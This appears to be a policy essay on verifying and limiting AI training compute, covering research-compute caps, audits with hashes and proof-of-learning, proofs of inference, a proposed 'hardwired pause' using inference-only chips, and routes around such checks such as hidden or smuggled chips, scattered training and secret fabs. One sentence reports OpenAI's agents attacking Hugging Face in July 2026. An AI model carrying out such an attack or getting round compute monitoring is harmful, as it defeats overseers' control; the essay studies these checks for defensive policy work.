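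ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its progress, because each further gain in capability takes several times more compute. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. It concludes that limits on American companies would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

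A percentage cap also allows more research computing as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would exceed the original 66% after a little over two years. The company would then be doing as much research as before the cap, though research would still be slower than without it.

Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, which is considerably stricter than a 15% cap.

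### Checking a job without seeing the model

An auditor must confirm that the chips in a company's records did what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. The second is easier to check from outside. Purchase records and chip registries show how many chips the company should have. Electricity meters provide a rough check, because a site that uses more power than those chips need may contain others. For rented chips, the auditor needs separate records from the cloud company.

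Power use does not reveal what a chip computed. Most proposals for checking this build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold in memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, which inspectors would use to test whether the reported run could have produced those weights. Inspectors would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on a large unrecorded stock.

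The fingerprint, known as a hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer can therefore hand over hashes during training without revealing the weights. If it later alters its records to hide something, they will no longer match the hashes.

Matching hashes prove only that the records have not changed since the developer made them. To check that the records were accurate to begin with, someone has to repeat some of the training. Shavit could draw on an existing technique, Proof-of-Learning, which *OVIG* (2026) describes in a review of such methods. The developer saves the model's state at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker can then start from one saved state, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the developer's.

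Random selection keeps the cost down. Suppose a run has 10,000 recorded segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If the auditor repeats 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The auditor would have repeated only 0.6% of the training. If the developer had falsified just 1%, the chance of detection would drop to 45%, so catching small violations requires many more checks.

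The auditor can repeat a segment without seeing the data or weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system in which the developer gives the customer hashes of intermediate results while adapting or running a model. The customer later picks a few layers and steps, and a protected part of a processor repeats them out of the operator's sight and reports whether the results match. Attestation lets the customer confirm that this hardware is genuine and runs the agreed program.

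### What works in 2026, and at what scale

Cryptographic proofs could replace much of this repetition. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of proof: that a certain model produced an answer, that a developer carried out every training step as claimed, and that the training had one particular property. For training, it describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because a developer can leave the large original model unchanged and train only a small addition to it.

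The largest recent demonstration is FlashProve, which covers inference by proving that a specific model gave a specific reply. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released it in early November 2026. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a single H100 can process about 110 tokens a second with FlashProve. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

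Creating proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Proving every reply is therefore infeasible for a large service. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the compute needed to serve customers, which is a large increase but conceivable for an audit.

FlashProve also requires the model to calculate with whole numbers, while commercial services use decimals and round them. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred wording, and none matched at every position. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a provider has swapped the model. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services and does not maintain the published code.

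*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives less certainty. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals a few entries that the checker picks at random. This shows that the answer is approximately right, but not that every step was correct.

Proofs for training are less developed, and *OVIG* describes them as still too resource-intensive and difficult for routine use in training large models. None of these demonstrations comes close to covering a frontier training run or everything a leading company computes. Basic disclosures do not require cryptographic proofs, because a company can log its jobs with ordinary software and an auditor can read the logs on site. The proofs would matter more if the company did not trust the auditor with its secrets.

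Dean and Larsen claim that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules. Companies could get false reports past weaker auditing. Nobody has yet tried such a system, and the importance of the 6% depends on what it is a percentage of. If it refers to the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might actually be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. If it refers to the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%.

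### Safety research that improves capabilities

Auditors cannot determine what counts as capabilities research by measuring chips. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. Tests that expose a model's weaknesses can show developers what to improve. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

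Their broad definition counts all such mixed work as capabilities research. That makes it harder for companies to relabel ordinary development as safety work, but much useful safety research would then compete with product development for the same 15%, and companies might cut the safety research first.

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a plan to avoid the problem. A company could count almost any work towards its minimum for safety research if it published the code and results, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was about safety. Few companies would give away a valuable new training method, so they would have little reason to count one as safety research. But some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help design a weapon. The rule would therefore need exceptions, which auditors would have to judge.

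### Trade secrets and the auditors' independence

The published percentages reveal fairly little, although a competitor that knew how many chips a company had could work out how much research the company was doing. The logs used to calculate the percentages are far more sensitive. They identify training methods, datasets and unreleased models, and they may contain customers' conversations. An auditor who worked for several companies would see the logs of each, and so would know more about the industry than any one company does.

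Companies will probably guard information about their chip use closely, judging by how they have dealt with safety evaluators. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new outside evaluators, though it says they choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information. When outside researchers reported on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said their main findings survived. More than 200 scientists have signed a letter asking for independent evaluations and protection from retaliation.

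Employees may also be unsure what they can tell an auditor. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this.

The evaluators are mostly small non-profit groups, and it is unclear who should pay them. If the companies pay them directly, the evaluators depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Companies could instead pay into a common fund that a public body distributes. Reading logs every two weeks at several companies would also take far more staff than testing a model before its release, and the people who understand such systems can earn much more working for the companies.

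### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

If the leading American companies agreed among themselves to adopt a 15% cap, they might be breaking the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. An analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their effects. These include agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, and a promise by rivals to develop AI more slowly could count as one. A court would then be unlikely to accept even a strong safety argument as a defense.

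In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

If the agreement were part of a legitimate joint project, a court would instead weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight therefore expects that a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own pace, would look very different from a promise to slow down together. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

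A company that publishes its own figures and limits its own research has made no agreement with anyone. But if several companies did this, regular reports could raise antitrust concerns, because each company would see every two weeks whether its rivals were still limiting their research, which is the same information members of a cartel need. A law that imposed the cap on every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than coordinating with each other.

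### Embedded evaluators and the reaction to pacing

Companies came closest to accepting such audits in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host independent evaluators and give them desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. OpenAI promised to do the same.

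Evaluators with that much access could also audit compute reports. Without these reports, one of Anthropic's newer commitments would be hard to verify. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to research more capable successors, and Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. To check such a rule, an auditor would need records of which model the company ran and for what purpose. The proposed logs contain this information.

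Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Published compute figures would answer part of this criticism, since a large training run would show up as a rise in capabilities research, but they would not prove when Anthropic had originally planned to start.

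Companies may already be giving evaluators less access than they promised. In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. If so, an auditor who needs complete job logs would probably meet more resistance than one who tests finished models.

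Others object more to a permanent cap than to the reports. Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, want companies to move resources away from automated AI research only once it passes a defined level of risk. They worry that badly designed rules could concentrate power in a few companies, and they are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. But they recommend giving the government more information about automated research and developing better verification technology now. Their plan would also need reliable compute records, even though a company might never have to reduce its automated research.

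The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary promises. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, attacked Amodei's proposed legislation as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. The same objection could apply to compute reports, which Sacks was not discussing, because a start-up would find it harder to pay for logging and audits than Anthropic would.

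In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would make frontier developers hire auditors licensed by the government. The auditors would judge both whether a company followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. This would give auditors a legal role, which the September promises do not. But the draft would also block many state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats signalled they would oppose it.

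## International limits on training and the proposal for inference-only chips

When one country limits its AI companies, foreign rivals gain time to catch up, so many proposals to slow AI development call for an agreement between states. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed one such agreement, a "hardwired pause", under which countries would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run finished ones.

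The working paper comes from the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley. Its central question, quoted by Weinberg (2026) in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, is whether a pause of at least ten years is feasible. The group assumes that world leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would discover cheating in reasonable time. It concludes that the pause is feasible, meaning that the United States and China could keep such an agreement if they wanted one.

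### How an inference-only chip differs from a GPU

Running a model takes one pass through its layers and leaves the weights unchanged. Training adds a second, backward pass to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training also needs very fast connections between chips because they must all share their results before the next step can begin.

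Holliday told the science magazine Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations needed for training. This is hard to do because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplications. If a chip can load any model and run any program, its owner can usually train on it too, though perhaps slowly. The H20, for example, is better suited to inference than training but can do both.

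The surest way to limit a chip to inference is to build the model into it. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas that has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently built into its circuits. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while drawing about 200 watts. No independent tests had confirmed these figures when AI Central described the chip.

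The HC1 holds a small model of 8 billion weights on a chip about as large as the H20's processor. At the same density, a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, would need:

400 ÷ 8 = 50 chips

The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small additions that change how a model behaves. Someone would have to train these on other hardware, but a pause would still need rules about them.

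Buyers have little reason to want a chip with a fixed model while better models appear every few months. In the Indian newspaper Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a pause would make such chips more attractive, because new frontier models would replace old ones more slowly.

A more flexible chip could accept new weights, but only if they carried the signature of an approved model. Companies could then correct a model without replacing the hardware. But this chip would need the same protection against tampering as one that requires a licence to run, and that protection is still at the research stage. Ansari rates a related function, proving that a particular model produced a particular answer, as near-term. He thinks providers could comply with a requirement for it within two or three years. An inspector could learn from the proof what a chip had run, but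 the proof would not stop the chip from running something else.

Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to make chips that are worse at training. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), a GPU uses only a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, because the work mainly needs memory. A chip with more memory and less arithmetic could serve customers well and still be slow at training.

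### Finding and replacing the existing chips

Ending production would still leave millions of GPUs in data centres, and companies would need time to make replacements. Until then, governments would have to register the existing chips and check that nobody was using them for frontier training. Fithian expects most to be easy to find, because businesses record expensive equipment in sales contracts and tax returns. Krueger (2026), a co-author of the working paper, says in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that the group's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Krueger campaigns for an immediate and indefinite moratorium.

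Smuggling is a good test of that figure. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, would be 0.1% of the world's stock only if the stock were:

660,000 ÷ 0.001 = 660 million H100s

At 700 watts each, 660 million chips would draw 462 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. Smuggled chips must therefore be far more than 0.1% of the total. But smugglers hide them mainly from American officials. If China joined a pause, its government could look for the chips using tax records, electricity bills and the police. The 99.9% figure is plausible only if the Chinese government searches thoroughly and declares what it finds.

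Even 0.1% could matter. Suppose the world has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, so that 20,000 escape the count. According to Fithian, training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those were Nvidia's B200s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, then repeating five months of that work on the hidden chips would take:

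100,000 × 5 × 2.3 ÷ 20,000 = 57.5 months

An evader would thus need almost five years to match an existing model, and the hidden chips might wear out in that time. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years. Such a short life would also make the phase-out cheaper, because owners would soon need to replace most of their chips anyway. The estimate may be too low, since smugglers were still finding buyers for the A100 several years after its 2020 launch. Chips stored unused also wear out more slowly.

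### Why a pause might not last ten years

As algorithms improve, someone evading the limits needs fewer chips. Mint acknowledges this, saying that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. On the same assumptions, training a model with ten times Astra's compute in one year would take about a million H100s:

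10 × 100,000 × 5 × 2.3 ÷ 12 = 958,000

The table shows how that number would fall during a pause, and when 20,000 hidden chips would be enough.

| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | H100s needed after 5 years | H100s needed after 10 years | When 20,000 H100s would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (middle estimate for 2012–2023) | 5,300 | 29 | 3.7 years |
| 14 months (slow end of that estimate) | 49,000 | 2,500 | 6.5 years |
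| 16 months (half the middle rate) | 71,000 | 5,300 | 7.4 years |
| 28 months (half the slow rate) | 217,000 | 49,000 | 13 years |

For the pause to last ten years, progress would have to slow to one halving about every 21 months. That is possible, because researchers test new algorithms by training models and would have far fewer chips for this, but it would be slower than even the low estimate for the recent past. Each time inspectors halved the hidden stock of chips, the pause would last only one halving period longer, or 14 months in the second row.

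*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game-theory model to study how long two rival countries would keep such an agreement. In the model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other country has to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. A hardwired pause would stop most of the growth in training compute, so cooperation should last considerably longer, although researchers could still find better algorithms.

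*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing a paper on enforcement, suggests that for every such policy there may be a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. On this view, governments should treat a pause as limited time to prepare something else.

### MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a different plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the total FLOP used in a training run and track AI chips. The agreement would halt development of superintelligence until developers could build it safely. MIRI considers this halt the only acceptable protection against AI systems taking control.

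*Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, sets out how an international agency, the ISIA, would check what chips are doing. The agency could limit the speed of connections between chips to make permitted inference easier to distinguish from prohibited training. If its methods could not give enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that they stayed off.

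MIRI's plan could start with today's hardware, but inspectors would have to monitor GPUs for as long as the plan lasted. The hardwired pause would need the same monitoring at first, then gradually less as inference-only chips replaced the GPUs. But it would also require a new generation of chips and inspections of the factories that make them.

According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, during which the industry would build safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, suggest a first option that would apply only to American companies, in which the government could require a company to use all its compute to serve customers. They regard this as a stopgap until there are rules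 that allow training to resume.

All these plans need exceptions, because training has many uses besides building frontier models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use GPUs for declared projects. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, would allow training that uses little compute or is limited to narrow, safe fields. Every exception gives inspectors more to check, because someone could use a permitted project to hide forbidden training.

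### What rival states could check about each other

A state would want to know whether its rival had declared all its chips and what those chips were doing. *The Closing Window* recommends gathering the chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor, then distinguishing training from inference without revealing too much about either. If states do not trust the monitoring, they could show each other everything their chips compute, which would expose secrets, or switch the chips off under inspection and lose the income from running models.

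*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how difficult the less intrusive kind of monitoring is. Its author would be confident in it only if engineers achieved at least one of the following:

- Proof of what the chips did with more than 95% of their computation. Too little capacity would then remain for a large hidden job.
- Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. This would erase the changing weights that training has to keep.
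- Repeating a sample of the model's answers on a trusted computer, strictly enough that the chips could hide almost no other data in their output (less than 0.01% of its capacity).

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian also told Nautilus that the verification tools would need time to become reliable, although he thought the size of a frontier run made verification easier. Detecting 100,000 chips training for months would require much less capable tools than detecting a few hundred.

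States could also use human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read company messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, and a large training run would be difficult to hide because so many employees know about it. But a Chinese inspector at OpenAI could learn what the US government is trying to keep from China, so both governments would agree to inspections only if they feared a secret training run more than espionage.

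Nuclear agreements offer a partial model. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited equipment to keep breakout time long enough for others to respond. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to break the rules. *AI breakout time* applies this idea to an AI pause and points out that lithography machines are much easier to trace than single GPUs because they cost about $400 million each rather than $40,000. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws a comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up the bomb. In Belfield's version, access to AI chips is a key incentive to join.

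The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest for inspections. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find later by wiping surfaces, but a GPU that trained a model last year looks the same as one that did not. Breakout time is also less stable for AI because the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by half every year or so, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

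### Many small sites and reinforcement learning

An evader might split a training run among many small data centres, none of which uses enough power to attract attention. So far, the scattered runs described by Ansari have produced models of up to 10 billion weights. Training one of that size on a trillion tokens would take:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

On the assumptions used above, Astra took about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15,000 times as much. Advancing the frontier this way would still require hundreds of thousands of chips, and splitting them up would not remove them from sales records. Scattered training therefore makes satellite images and power meters less useful but does little to undermine a good count of chips. It becomes more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the number of chips an evader needs.

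Reinforcement learning is a harder problem, because much of it is inference. In principle, inference-only chips could do that part while a few hidden GPUs update the weights. Chips with a fixed model would make this difficult, since they would be running an outdated version after the first few updates. Chips that run only approved models would not run the updated one. Ordinary GPUs could run the updated model, so the risk is greatest before they are fully phased out.

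The number of GPUs needed can also be small. An evader with 1,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's conversion of V3 into R1 in about six days. A frontier model would need more, and the evader would first have to obtain its weights.

Some progress would also continue during a pause. Users could still let an approved model reason for longer or combine many copies of it, and cheap inference chips would make both more common. Those copies could also work on better training algorithms for use after the pause or in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses using classifiers to search prompts, answers and tool use for forbidden research. It notes that because inference needs so few chips, this method would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster. The method would also require monitoring a vast number of private conversations.

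### Secret chip factories

A country might also make new training chips in secret. To make the most advanced ones, it would have to copy or conceal parts of a very narrow supply chain. Each of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML buys the machines' mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could prevent secret supply chains by monitoring a small number of key suppliers.

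China is a difficult case because it already makes AI chips without the best kind of lithography machine. Fithian says China can build the second-best kind but still needs some parts from abroad. Over ten years, it might learn to make those parts too. A pause would therefore require inspectors inside factories in China, as well as in Taiwan and South Korea.

Those inspectors would have to check chips as well as look for secret buildings. Inference-only chips could come from the same production lines as GPUs, so inspectors would need to confirm that each design could not be used for training and that the finished chips matched the design. They could take samples apart, as the designers of FlexHEG propose, with the same loss of secrecy for manufacturers. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday agree that governments would have to monitor chipmaking strictly.

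### What a pause would cost

Krueger says a hardwired pause would not ruin the American economy, mainly because companies could keep selling the use of existing models and chip factories could keep producing hardware to run them. The plan would therefore cost the economy much less than switching GPUs off. If specialised chips are as efficient as Taalas claims, some AI services could even become cheaper during the pause.

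The largest loss would be the benefits of models that were never trained, which could include better medical research or software and are hard to value. Companies that have borrowed heavily to build training clusters would also lose much of the income they expected, even if they could use the chips for inference until the phase-out. Researchers who train their own models, such as those studying proteins, would have to apply to the scientific preserves or stay within permitted limits. Businesses that regularly retrain smaller models on new data would face the same problem.

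If GPU production stopped before inference-only chips were ready, customers would face a shortage and prices would rise. If production continued until then, companies would have a strong reason to buy as many GPUs as possible, and inspectors would have more chips to monitor. Governments could reduce these risks by paying for the new designs before agreeing to a pause.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

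Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, and Axios reported that they would also set up a channel for AI incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and to develop guidelines with China on rapid gains in AI capability. Preparing verification measures would be useful even without an agreement to pause, since the tools take years to build.

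*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. That does not mean they would accept a ten-year halt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the biggest obstacle, though he thought serious cyberattacks could change it quickly.

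Chinese experts have been unenthusiastic about the idea. On 3 December, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported that Chinese AI researchers opposed a general slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before it called for a slowdown in June. These are academics' views, so they are only indirect evidence of what Beijing would accept in negotiations.

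American export policy complicates any talks. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use for the most advanced models. In November, while the dialogue was still new, the United States began to restrict those rentals. China could see a proposed pause as another attempt to hold it back, though it may have more reason to accept one if it expects to fall further behind. An agreement between the United States and China would also not be enough, because Malaysia and other countries that host the rented chips would have to let inspectors in.

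*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, expresses doubt that states still have the political capacity to stop. It treats the case for a verified slowdown among the few actors at the frontier as a serious one, but argues that geopolitics is making such a slowdown steadily less likely.

### Who would gain from a freeze

A pause that began in 2027 would probably start with American companies in the lead. It would stop them from moving further ahead and, depending on what it banned, could also stop others from catching up. If it banned only models more capable than today's best, Chinese and European developers could continue until they reached that level. The hardwired pause would make that difficult by taking away the chips they need for training. In Gan's model, a follower also learns less from the leader's work as the gap closes,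 so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

The companies whose models received approval would gain the most. If chips ran only those models, new competitors could not enter the market, and customers would depend on the same few suppliers for years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Governments could set prices or require companies to license their models to any chip maker. They would also have to decide who approves models and on what grounds. The approving body would have influence over what AI systems may tell people in every participating country.

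States without a leading developer have a further reason to worry about a ten-year pause, which could prevent them from building advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, to do this before their dependence deepens. It cites the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. These countries might accept a pause in return for inference-only chips, access to the scientific preserves and a vote on which models to approve. Krueger expects such chips to be useless for advancing the frontier even if stolen or smuggled, so exporters might be more willing to supply them than GPUs. But the buyers would still depend on other countries for both the chips and the models.

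## Publicly funded computing power

Governments can also subsidise computing power. They buy machines, or time on someone else's, and give access to researchers, small companies or projects whose purpose they want to support. This requires no inspectors or new kinds of chip, and few people have a reason to evade the scheme because they apply for the help. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all run such programmes.

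### Who lacks computing power

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and only about a tenth could use H100s. The sample is small, and researchers who are short of chips may have been more likely to respond. An earlier CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, *“The Main Resource is the Human”* (Musser and colleagues, 2023), found that respondents were more likely to see a lack of skilled people than a lack of compute as the main limit on their work. Both results can be right, because many good research questions don't require training a large model.

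The gap between countries is wider. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu mapped the data centres where major cloud companies rent out AI chips. Only about 30 countries had one, and American and Chinese companies ran the great majority. The map leaves out public supercomputers and machines that companies keep for themselves, so a country missing from it may still have some chips. The paper also distinguishes between control over the territory where a data centre stands, the company that runs it, and the supply of its chips. A country can control the territory without controlling the company or the chip supply.

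### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pools other organisations' machines, so its total number of chips is hard to state. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, according to GovExec (2026). Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and models. Researchers and teachers in the United States apply through a national portal. The pilot began under Executive Order 14110 and continued after the order was revoked.

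By autumn 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later the NSF counted over 800 projects. Use clearly grew, but it may not have doubled, because one team can run several projects.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September the NSF instead announced a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with a partner in Texas. It will run the portal, coordinate the providers and train users. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), and Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says it pays for operations, not for buying infrastructure. Even if the centre spent all of it on renting H100s at the $5.60 an hour assumed earlier, the yearly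 $7 million would not go far:

7,000,000 ÷ 5.60 = 1.25 million chip-hours

1,250,000 ÷ 8,760 hours a year = 143 chips

The federal task force that designed NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR now has a permanent organisation, but it still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

Britain buys its own machines for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which opened in July 2025 with two of them. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. Dawn in Cambridge had 1,024 Intel chips. Neither number had changed by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question.

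The expansion since then has been in Cambridge. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that the new machine would make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful. The university has launched it as Zenith, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists it in place of Dawn. Zenith's two systems rank 67th and 68th on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest publicly ranked supercomputers, according to the trade publication Capacity.

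The machines are free to use, but projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes three ways to apply. The last column of the table shows how many chips each award would keep running around the clock.

| Route | Who may apply | GPU-hours | Period | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
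| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Teams with larger projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |

For the Innovator route, assessors judge a project's scope, its likely contribution to AI research and whether it needs the computing time it requests. According to StartupMag, a site for start-ups, they then sort applications into three tiers. Top-tier projects get time first, and a partial lottery among the middle tier can allocate what is left. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, and the science ministry make the final decision. Separate calls offer 200,000 or 1,000,000 GPU-hours to scientists in fields the government has prioritised.

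The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times as large. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the science ministry, describes the next big purchase, a £750 million machine. A first part needing up to 10 megawatts should open in early 2028, and the full system should need 20 to 30 megawatts by the 2029/30 financial year. In July 2026 the ministry was still looking for a site.

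At the H100's power draw, 30 megawatts would run about 24,000 chips, while 20 times Isambard-AI's chip count is about 109,000. The target therefore depends on much more efficient chips, additional machines, or both.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

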